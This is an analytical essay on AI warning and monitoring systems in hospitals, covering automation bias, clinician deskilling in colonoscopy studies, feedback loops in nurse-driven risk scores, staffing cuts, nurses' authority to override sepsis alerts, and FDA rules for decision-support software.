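Showing clinicians the AI's reasons, a popular proposal for helping them reject bad reasoning, did not clearly help in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. About half of the clinicians received an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with this explanation and 11.3 without it, a difference that chance could explain. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong advice.

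An explanation also comes only with a warning or a diagnosis, so it doesn't help a patient who has neither. It would be more useful to show a nurse looking at a low score how old the data are. "Last breathing rate 22:00" would tell her at a glance that the 02:00 score contains nothing new.

Confidence ratings have worked better. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a confidence rating and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

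The traffic light may work less well on real errors. The researchers created the errors in the study by altering the recommendations, and another model has a good chance of spotting a mistake that it would not have made itself. But when a misleading case leads a model to make a mistake, other models may well make the same one. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors resemble one another more than they resemble doctors' errors, so the light could be green for some of the most dangerous mistakes.

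The physicians in Qazi's study had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output, but planted errors still misled them. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. Rosbach and colleagues found that staff who had more years in pathology, or were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. The best protection may therefore be skill at the task itself, which takes far longer than 20 hours to acquire and which clinicians may lose if software does the work for years.

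### Rejecting correct warnings

Clinicians also ignore correct advice from machines, and a hospital that worries only about over-reliance could make this worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 mostly failed to obtain or adopt its better answers.

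Everett's trial used the same cases as Goh's about a year later, and its clinicians benefited from software designed for a clinician and the model to work through a case together. The model alone scored about the same in both trials, so the improvement probably came from how the software presented its answers, though Everett's clinicians were also more used to language models. Clinicians' stubbornness therefore explains only part of Goh's result.

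Clinicians do sometimes resist AI advice, however. Rosbach and colleagues found pathologists reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with a contrary AI estimate only 67 times in 560, and 29 of those changes corrected a mistake. In the AI Consult trial, clinicians completely ignored 23% of red warnings, although reviewers judged nearly all of the advice sound. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of both this algorithm aversion and automation bias.

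Direct evidence of patients harmed by a rejected warning is scarce, partly because records rarely show why a doctor dismissed one, but the likely harm is easy to estimate. If training in scepticism lowered the number of patients rescued in the sepsis example from 24 to 16, it would need to prevent more than 8 misses among patients the algorithm did not flag to be worthwhile.

Such training might easily fail that test, because the same clinician can trust a machine too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it does not. A nurse worn down by false alarms may dismiss the next warning and still feel reassured by a clear screen. Taib's readers behaved similarly. With AI, they were better at dismissing its false marks and worse at finding the cancers it had left unmarked. Reminding them that the program makes mistakes might have made them dismiss more marks, including correct ones, without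 making them recheck the unmarked images.

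## Loss of skill and of the human signals the algorithm needs

Skill loss lasts longer than over-reliance in a single case, because a clinician who has stopped practising a task may do it badly even when she knows the software is off. The argument that automation causes such a loss is much older than medical AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made it about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over if it failed.

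### Practice and the rare hard case

Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may now be inexperienced at running it. But operators take over only when something has gone wrong, and then they need more skill than usual. Automation removes the easy parts of the job, which had given operators practice for the hard parts. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

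Classroom teaching doesn't replace hands-on practice, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. At manually controlled plants, some arrived up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for it, which someone who has to step in suddenly can't do.

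Software that reads heart tracings could have the same effect. In the earlier example, such software found about 40 of the 50 blocked arteries among 1,000 patients with chest pain. A junior doctor who reads each tracing before seeing the software's result has 50 chances to find a blockage without help, but if she always sees the result first, she has only about 10, all on tracings where the software missed the blockage.

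The argument is weaker for a true backup, because staff keep practising their own checks. A nurse, for example, still examines every patient when software also calculates a risk. Bainbridge's paper even supports ward alarms. She cites studies showing that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. She also raises the problem of who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

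### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of skill loss from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Colonoscopy is not time-critical, because an adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, but researchers can measure a doctor's performance with a standard score. This score, the adenoma detection rate, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

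*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for marking possible growths on the screen. The software was then on some days and off others, in random order. The study mainly compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

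| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment, mainly for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI, which would be a change in effort more than in ability. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust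 the software to spot growths may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining instead. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is absent or wrong.

A change in the patients may also explain the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not account for. Doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

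The examinations with the software on make this explanation more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. That gain would have taken the earlier 28.4% to about 36%, but the actual figure was 25.3%. Such software often helps less in routine practice than in trials, but even if it had added nothing, detection should have stayed near 28%. The doctors may have become worse even with help, there may have been fewer adenomas to find, or the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% may be chance.

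Two other details make the result less alarming. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their earlier figures were partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

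If the fall was real, it would also make AI look better in trials. In the second period, the software seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were below the original one. The same bias could affect any hospital trial in which the same staff work both with and without the software.

### Attempts to repeat the result

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

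| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. However, the software had not helped these doctors, so they may have relied on it very little. The less experienced doctors benefited from it, and their unaided detection did not fall significantly afterwards, although three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

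The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection rates did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the software's developers were on the research team. Over three years, doctors may also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

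These results make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, but they don't rule out that doctors perform worse on days when the software is off. Bainbridge's argument implies that doctors who learned the procedure with AI from the start are most at risk, and none of the three studies followed such doctors.

Direct evidence from emergency and ward care is much harder to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for studies in any specialty of how doctors perform unaided after exposure to AI, and the Polish study is the only such study among its main sources. It omits the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may omit others. Clinicians expect a loss of skill. One interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" of heart tracings.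 Respondents to the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* worried that doctors used to constant help would feel helpless if the system failed. These opinions come from people who know the work, but they do not measure anyone's skill.

### When the algorithm depends on nurses' worry

A ward monitor can also lose accuracy when nurses change how they work. CONCERN is especially vulnerable because its scores depend on the extra checks and notes that worried nurses make. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) reports that the timing of those entries also matters. *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) reports that the developers found a strong signal in whether some measurements existed at all, such as a white blood cell count at 2 a.m. Even a normal result would indicate that someone had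 thought the test worth doing.

If nurses watched less because the system was watching, the signal would weaken in the following way.

1. A nurse dislikes a patient's colour and checks him at one, two and three in the morning, although the schedule asks for a check every four hours.
2. The extra entries raise his score, and his icon turns from green to yellow.
3. Over the following months, the nurse and her colleagues find that the icon is usually right. They begin to look at it before deciding whether a patient needs another visit.
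4. Another patient seems slightly unwell. His icon is green, so nobody makes an extra visit, and his record contains only routine entries.
5. The developers trained the program on records from nurses who did visit the patients they were worried about. The lack of extra entries therefore keeps his score low, and the icon stays green.

CONCERN can make worse errors than a monitor working from old readings, because it counts missing entries as a sign that the patient is well.

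As an invented example, suppose 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and nurses make extra checks on 60 of them. The program flags 80% of those 60 and 10% of the other 40, or 52 patients in total. If nurses come to make extra checks on only 40, the program flags 32 of those and 6 of the other 60, or 38 in total. The backup can therefore weaken along with the nurses' checks, even if the software stays the same.

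The loop could also raise scores, even after a false alarm. A yellow icon may prompt extra checks, which the algorithm then counts as further signs of clinicians' worry.

Rossetti recognises the general problem. In her presentation, she links the way staff record data to nursing practice, the record and the model's inputs, and predicts that AI will probably force new patterns of practice and documentation. She does not report measuring whether nurses check patients less once CONCERN is running. If they did, any resulting loss of signal was evidently too small to cancel CONCERN's benefit during the trial. The trial's records should allow a direct test by comparing the number of unscheduled checks on units with and without the icon, early and late in the trial.

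Rossetti also describes a mildly reassuring natural experiment from the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals relaxed their documentation rules and nurses with heavy workloads could decide what to leave out. They kept recording vital signs and other essential assessments, but recorded fewer routine items, such as whether a patient's arm band was on. Nurses seem to prioritize useful measurements when time is short, though they may be less careful about this when they believe a system is monitoring the patient for them.

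Automatic sensors might weaken the signal sooner. A device that recorded breathing every few minutes would solve the problem of uncounted breaths on the surgical ward, but every patient would then have an entry at 2 a.m., so an entry would no longer show that a nurse had chosen to check. Developers would need to separate the readings nurses chose to take from those a device took on schedule. Hospitals would also need to give nurses time for the extra visits, and Rossetti's advice on nursing surveillance is to "protect that time".

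### What a retrained model learns from rescued patients

Successful warnings can also spoil the data developers use to build the next model. Suppose a hospital sets its alert threshold at a 10% risk of deterioration. A group of 1,000 patients with fast breathing and slightly raised lactate has a true risk of 12% under ordinary care, so the first model flags them all. Staff respond, and early treatment prevents a third of the deteriorations. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, which show a deterioration rate of 8% for this group, below the threshold.

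| Model in use | Warning for this group | Patients who deteriorate | Risk in the new records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 120 | 12% |
| First model | Yes | 80 | 8% |
| Retrained model | No | 120 | 12% |

The retrained model assigns a risk of 8% to patients with fast breathing and a raised lactate, but their risk was that low only because staff had responded to the warnings. The model stops flagging these patients, and 40 more of them deteriorate. Patients with a true risk of 40% would have a recorded risk of about 27% and would still be flagged, so patients whose true risk is just above the threshold lose their warnings first.

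An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake. On the most recent records, the retrained model's estimate of 8% is correct and the original estimate of 12% is too high, so the retrained model would score better despite being the worse model. This matters in practice because hospitals can retrain Epic's revised sepsis model on their own patients.

Hospitals could train only on records from before the warnings began, but those become outdated as patients and treatments change. They could include treatment among the model's inputs, but its predictions might then depend on what clinicians already suspect, as those of Epic's first model seem to have done. Withholding warnings from a few patients at random would give the cleanest data but could harm those patients. The Danish researchers who compared machine learning with NEWS reweighted their data to allow for treatment. This avoids withholding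 warnings but works only if the records contain enough information to account for why some patients received treatment and others did not.

### When the system goes down

In May 2024 a ransomware attack cut off the electronic records of Ascension, an American group of about 140 hospitals. According to the group's public statements, the attack also disrupted some phone systems and the systems for ordering certain tests and medicines. Staff switched to paper, and several hospitals diverted ambulances. The group finished restoring access to the records in mid-June.

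A program that calculates risk from the electronic record cannot run during such an attack. Nurses have to take the measurements, notice the trend and decide whom to call without a prompt, while paper charts and handwritten orders slow the rest of their work. This is Bainbridge's takeover problem, in which people need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but their workload is heavier. Researchers cannot use the attack to measure the harm from losing warnings alone, because staff lost so much else at the same time.

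The Norwegian colonoscopy result is of limited reassurance because those doctors worked without the software for an extended period, during which any lapse in skill may have faded. Hospital staff can lose their software suddenly, so the Polish comparison is more relevant, despite its weaknesses.

Simple scores such as NEWS have an advantage in an outage because a nurse who still remembers how can calculate them by hand, which nobody can do with a CONCERN score. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion that industrial plants use directly wired displays for the main information and computer displays for the detail. The equivalent on a ward would be bedside monitors that work without the hospital network and a supply of paper NEWS charts.

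Staff know about a complete outage, but if only the feed of laboratory results fails, the screen may keep showing a green icon for low risk. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, so a monitor that has lost part of its data should show a blank instead.

Staff can also practise for an outage. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. In the earlier example, the backup rescued 24 of every 1,000 patients with sepsis, so a hospital that treated 1,000 such patients a year and switched the backup off one day a month would rescue about one fewer patient a year. Simulation avoids that loss, though Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Doctors would also stay in practice if they committed to their own reading of a heart tracing before seeing the software's, and every patient would still get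 the second check.

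## Staffing decisions and the authority to override

A nurse who comes to rely on a monitor gradually becomes less thorough in her own checks, often without noticing. Managers can remove those checks with a single decision. They can dismiss the staff who do them, or assign each nurse more patients because a monitor is in place, until there is no longer time for some checks. They can also adopt a protocol in which a warning determines the next step regardless of the bedside nurse's judgment. Each of these decisions turns the backup into a replacement, even though no clinician has chosen to rely on it more.

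### The monitor technicians in Springfield

Patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm often wear electrodes that send a continuous tracing to a central screen, an arrangement called telemetry. Technicians watch the screens and tell the nurses when a rhythm changes. In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio was phasing out these technicians. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reports that dozens of jobs were involved, citing the Springfield News-Sun and the local television station WDTN.

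The hospital told the News-Sun that it was "upgrading patient monitoring technology across our hospitals" to bring critical information closer to the bedside. Wilkins calls the new technology AI, but the hospital does not in its quoted statement, and he names no product. Fox reports in *Bon Secours taps Philips for 10-year patient monitoring collaboration* that the hospital's parent, Bon Secours Mercy Health, agreed in 2024 to install new Philips monitors at 49 hospitals over three years. HIT Consultant describes another of the parent's projects, which gives nurses shared handsets that receive Philips alerts. Springfield's change may be part of this program, but only the timing suggests it.

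The technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, told WDTN that it was meeting administrators to "determine next steps" for the people affected. Its statement concerned jobs more than patients. The safety objections in Wilkins's article (more false alarms for nurses, exposure to outages and cyberattacks, and automation bias) are his own. A commenter on WDTN's Facebook page, whose mother was having surgery at the hospital, wrote that the change would mean more work for nurses and claimed to have spoken to several of them that day.

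Besides monitoring patients, telemetry technicians help with patient care, fetch supplies, take specimens to the laboratory and collect blood, according to Mercy Health's job listing *Telemetry Monitor Technician*. Monitoring software does none of these other tasks, so if it replaces the technicians, someone else on the ward will have to do them.

The larger question is how the new equipment will filter alarms. Catholic Health World reported in 2020 that central staff at a separate Mercy system in Missouri monitored about 38,000 alarms a day from four hospitals, or 26 a minute. Suppose a technician sees 400 alarms from 20 patients in a shift and passes on the 20 that matter. Four nurses with five patients each then get an average of 5 calls. If the new equipment sends every alarm straight to their handsets, they get an average of 100. If it filters as well as the technician did, they still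 get 5, and each comes sooner because nobody has to relay it. The hospital's stated reason could be sound, but the hospital did not explain in its public statement how the filtering will work.

A hospital can also make this change look better than it is by comparing the software with a technician working alone. Suppose a technician detects 90 of 100 dangerous rhythms, and the software detects 95, including 7 of the 10 that the technician misses. The technician alone misses 10, the software alone misses 5, and the two together miss 3. Telemetry monitors already sound their own alarms, so a hospital that removes its technicians may be increasing misses from 3 to 5 rather than reducing them from 10 to 5.

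Cleveland Clinic kept its technicians and gave them an algorithm. In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced technology and innovative staffing push the envelope in cardiac monitoring*, a doctor says that about a dozen technicians watch 1,100 to 1,200 patients, with software drawing their attention to the ones who need it. Each technician watches nearly 100 patients, so this arrangement saves labour too. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* reports that the unit's rate of accurately detecting and reporting an impending cardiac arrest rose from 79% to 84%. This doesn't prove Springfield wrong without figures from a hospital that has the software but no technicians. Springfield could find out by timing how long a nurse takes to reach a patient after a dangerous rhythm begins, before and after the technicians leave.

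### More patients for each nurse

Giving a nurse a sixth patient attracts less attention than dismissing a technician, but it cuts her time for each patient from 12 minutes an hour to 10. In the earlier sepsis example, the backup's benefit disappeared if staff's own misses rose from 100 to about 132. Nobody has measured whether one more patient per nurse would cause that increase. It might not, since the studies linking thin staffing to deaths mostly found small effects.

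Good results from ward monitors don't justify giving each nurse an extra patient. None of the studies of these monitors tested one alongside fewer nurses, and Kaiser's hospitals added rapid response staff when they introduced their monitors.

Hospitals and the US government say there are too few nurses to hire. Wells and Park (2026) call this shortage a myth in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. They point to more than 7 million licensed nurses in the United States and blame cost-cutting for understaffed wards, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The number of licences can't settle the dispute, because it includes people who have left nursing or work outside hospitals. Both sides could be right if there are plenty of nurses but too few will work on wards at the pay and workload on offer. In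 that case, a hospital that uses software to cover more patients with the same staff may drive more nurses away.

Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June 2026, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticised hospitals' use of AI. The sample was not random, and the researchers acknowledge they can't say how common the nurses' experiences are.

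Some of the nurses said that Timpani, scheduling software that HCA Healthcare uses in more than 130 hospitals, had made them work six days in a row and, in one case, left an intensive care shift badly understaffed. HCA replied that comments from 16 people in a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool. That is a fair objection to any claim about how often this happens, but even one understaffed intensive care shift is worth investigating. Timpani helps determine whether a nurse is free when a warning comes, even though it does not diagnose patients.

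### What hospitals can show

The hospitals' best argument is that no nurse can watch every patient all the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026) describes a nurse in Pennsylvania, Anna Stone, who noticed on her first round that a patient's heart rate was high. Before she could look at his chart, a critical care doctor arrived because a monitor had detected a drop in the patient's oxygen. St. Luke's uses the Epic Deterioration Index with a sensor on the patient's finger, and sends most alerts to a nurse in a remote centre. The newspaper describes the monitor as an extra set of eyes, not a replacement for in-person checks.

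St. Luke's says the system contributed to a 34% fall in cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024, while survival among patients who had one rose from 24% to 36%. For every 100 arrests and 76 deaths before, there would be 66 arrests and about 42 deaths afterwards, a drop in deaths of almost half.

The newspaper gives no comparison group, and do-not-resuscitate orders could explain part of the change. If earlier attention to dying patients led to more such orders, as may have happened in the older British study of automated notifications, staff would attempt to resuscitate fewer patients, and those patients would have better chances of survival. The randomised trial of CONCERN is stronger evidence that a monitor can save lives, but it tested an icon that nurses were free to ignore, and it did not reduce the number of nurses.

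Evidence is mixed on whether technology reduces nurses' routine work. In Cleveland Clinic's *Technology is improving accessibility to patient vitals*, a nurse manager says that nurses, who often had to wait for a printer before, can now use electronic tracings to interpret the strips for their four or five patients in about ten minutes. But TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 63% of 202 nurses surveyed by Black Book Research in August 2026 said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones. The survey covered every kind of AI at work, including software that writes notes, so a good heart monitor could still save time.

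### What the unions can show

National Nurses United argues that these systems raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice, and give hospitals an excuse not to hire. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union does not reject AI altogether. The complaint about false alarms has the best support, and the evidence for it does not depend on the union's own surveys. At Tufts, Epic's revised sepsis model still raised six false alarms for each true one.

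Nurses probably also notice things the software cannot. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that records leave out how patients answer questions and how they walk. The evidence that nurses are losing this judgement is much weaker. Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses Association says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that newer clinicians are already losing skills where hospitals use AI in triage, but she offers no measurements. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan trauma centre, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. After years of training nurses, he can compare them with earlier groups, but this is still one person's impression.

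In the Springfield case, a hospital removed people who watched patients. The claim that AI was a pretext for this cut would be true only if management wanted the cut anyway, and nothing public establishes that.

The surveys are most useful for showing who may overrule the software. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that in a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% said they were allowed to override it, 31% said they were not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Roughly 160 nurses, or 16% of all respondents, therefore disagreed with the software and could not overrule it on their own authority.

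Becker's Hospital Review does not mention any random sampling, and nurses with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's questions. The 16% therefore can't be applied to American nurses in general. The survey also recorded nurses' beliefs, and some of the choices they objected to may have been right.

In the Black Book survey, which was not run by a union, only 38% of nurses felt safe overriding AI. TechTarget does not say how Black Book found its respondents, and even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Other answers suggest how nurses cope when they don't feel safe. Almost half used workarounds to reduce alerts, a third were less willing to report a near miss, and 52% had changed the order of care or the timing of their notes to avoid a bad mark from the software. Changing the timing of notes could mislead a program like CONCERN, which relies on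 when nurses make their entries.

### Adam Hart and Melissa Beebe

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who had come by ambulance a few years earlier with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

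Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and he warned that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the software's maker as unknown, and the story is Hart's own account. Nobody can be sure that the fluids would have harmed her.

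The algorithm may have been right. The woman had very low blood pressure and could well have had sepsis, and nothing in the story rules it out. The danger came from the protocol, which called for fluids whenever the algorithm flagged a patient and made no exception for kidney failure, so even a perfectly accurate algorithm would have led to the same argument.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, complied with a sepsis alert she thought was wrong. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode it herself and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which cost money and exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative.

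UC Davis gave the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the case, a different account of its rules. The hospital said it recommended that nurses draw blood after an alert but did not require it, and that a nurse who disagreed should use her judgement and contact the doctor. It said it would discipline a nurse for an override only if the override was "blatantly against standards of care".

Beebe's case is a weaker argument against the software than Hart's. Most sepsis warnings are false, and the blood draw is meant to find the few that are not, so a negative result doesn't show that the test was a mistake. Leukaemia also makes infection more dangerous. If one in eight such alerts is correct, many doctors would accept seven needless blood draws to find one case, but few would accept giving needless infusions to seven patients with failing kidneys.

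Her case is better evidence of how an optional rule becomes compulsory in practice. Drawing blood takes a few minutes, while an override means phoning a busy doctor to argue that the alert is wrong. Nobody questions a nurse who complies and gets a negative test, but if she overrides the alert and the patient has sepsis, the record shows that the hospital warned her. Even a nurse who was right in seven out of eight overrides could conclude that the one mistake made overriding too risky.

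### How a score becomes an order

The algorithm produces only a number. The hospital turns that number into an order in several steps, each of which discards information the nurse might have used.

1. The program estimates a risk, say 12%.
2. The hospital's threshold converts the estimate into a flag, so a patient at 12% and a patient at 70% look the same on the screen.
3. A protocol attaches an action to the flag, such as a blood test or fluids.
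4. The protocol gives one person the job of carrying out the action and another the power to cancel it. If a nurse has the job and only a doctor has the power, her objection depends on someone who may not have seen the patient.
5. Managers count how often staff complete the action. A justified override and a forgotten task can both count as failures.

The hospital controls every step except the first and can change those steps without changing the model. It could write the protocol as "start fluids unless the patient is on dialysis", or let the nurse who has examined the patient postpone treatment while she calls the doctor. Bedside nurses would probably have spotted both exceptions, kidney failure and leukaemia, in a draft. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, admits that he staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. *Brad Goettl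 wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) reports that the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise wants nurses to take part in such decisions.

### When staff are free to ignore the warning

Hospitals have good reason to make warnings binding, since clinicians often don't act on optional ones, and a warning that staff can dismiss with one click may not save any patients. Doctors in the MARS-ED trial almost never changed a patient's treatment after seeing the risk score, and Penda's clinicians ignored nearly a quarter of red warnings.

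Nurses may have to persuade doctors to act on an AI's warning. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a sepsis warning system in which nurses had to phone doctors about flagged patients. One nurse, Sarro, said they gathered more information first "to arm ourselves for that phone call". Because the doctor could refuse, someone looked at the patient's case again before treatment started. This was useful, but it took time that a patient with sepsis might not have.

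CONCERN's results suggest that staff sometimes act on optional warnings. According to Becker's Hospital Review, nurses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston were reluctant to use CONCERN until the hospital's leaders assured them it was meant to support their judgement.

A hospital can also make part of the response compulsory. In SCREEN, the Saudi trial with fewer deaths, a nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge the alert, but they still chose the treatment. The next table compares three rules for a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients. Its algorithm flags 1,400 patients, of whom 150 have sepsis that staff have recognised, 50 have sepsis that staff have overlooked, and 1,200 do not have sepsis. An examination takes ten minutes and leads staff to treat 80% of the overlooked cases and 10% of the false alarms. If responding to the warning is optional, staff examine 40% of flagged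 patients.

| Rule | Overlooked patients treated | Patients treated needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff may ignore the warning | 16 | 48 |
| Staff must examine the patient, then decide | 40 | 120 |
| Staff must treat the patient | 50 | 1,200 |

Compulsory examination reaches 24 more of the overlooked patients. Compulsory treatment reaches only another 10 and leads to 1,080 more needless treatments, so it makes sense only if the treatment is almost harmless or examination is poor at catching overlooked cases. If examination caught just 20% of those cases, compulsory treatment would reach 40 more patients than examination would, and the choice would be harder.

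In this example, compulsory examinations also take 140 hours more than optional ones. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert from the central monitoring team, and that this pulls nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. He estimates that about half the alerts are false. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and monitors the tools.

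If Mitchell's estimate is right, Kaiser's alerts are far more accurate than the sepsis warnings at Michigan or Tufts, and one useful visit in two would normally be a good rate. His objection makes most sense on a ward where nurses have no spare time, because a nurse there has to leave a patient she is worried about to check one she is not. She needs permission to finish with the sicker patient first, or a colleague who can answer the alert for her. If the hospital has also used the monitor to justify giving her a sixth patient, that colleague probably has six too and may be unable to help.

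## Regulation, liability and hospitals' own testing

Regulators decide which monitors companies may sell as medical devices, courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed, and hospitals decide how staff must respond to a monitor's warning. Each hospital also has to test whether a monitor will catch the patients its staff miss, because neither regulators nor courts can tell it that.

### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

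The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps clinicians diagnose disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria.

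1. Input: it does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. Information: it works from ordinary medical information, such as a blood pressure reading or a laboratory result.
3. Recommendation: it supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. Independent review: the professional can examine the basis for the recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

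The input test excludes software that reads heart tracings, stroke scans and chest X-rays from the exemption. A program that uses only charted vital signs and blood results might pass, because the FDA says routine readings taken at separate times generally don't form a pattern. Whether such a program is exempt then depends on the recommendation and independent-review tests.

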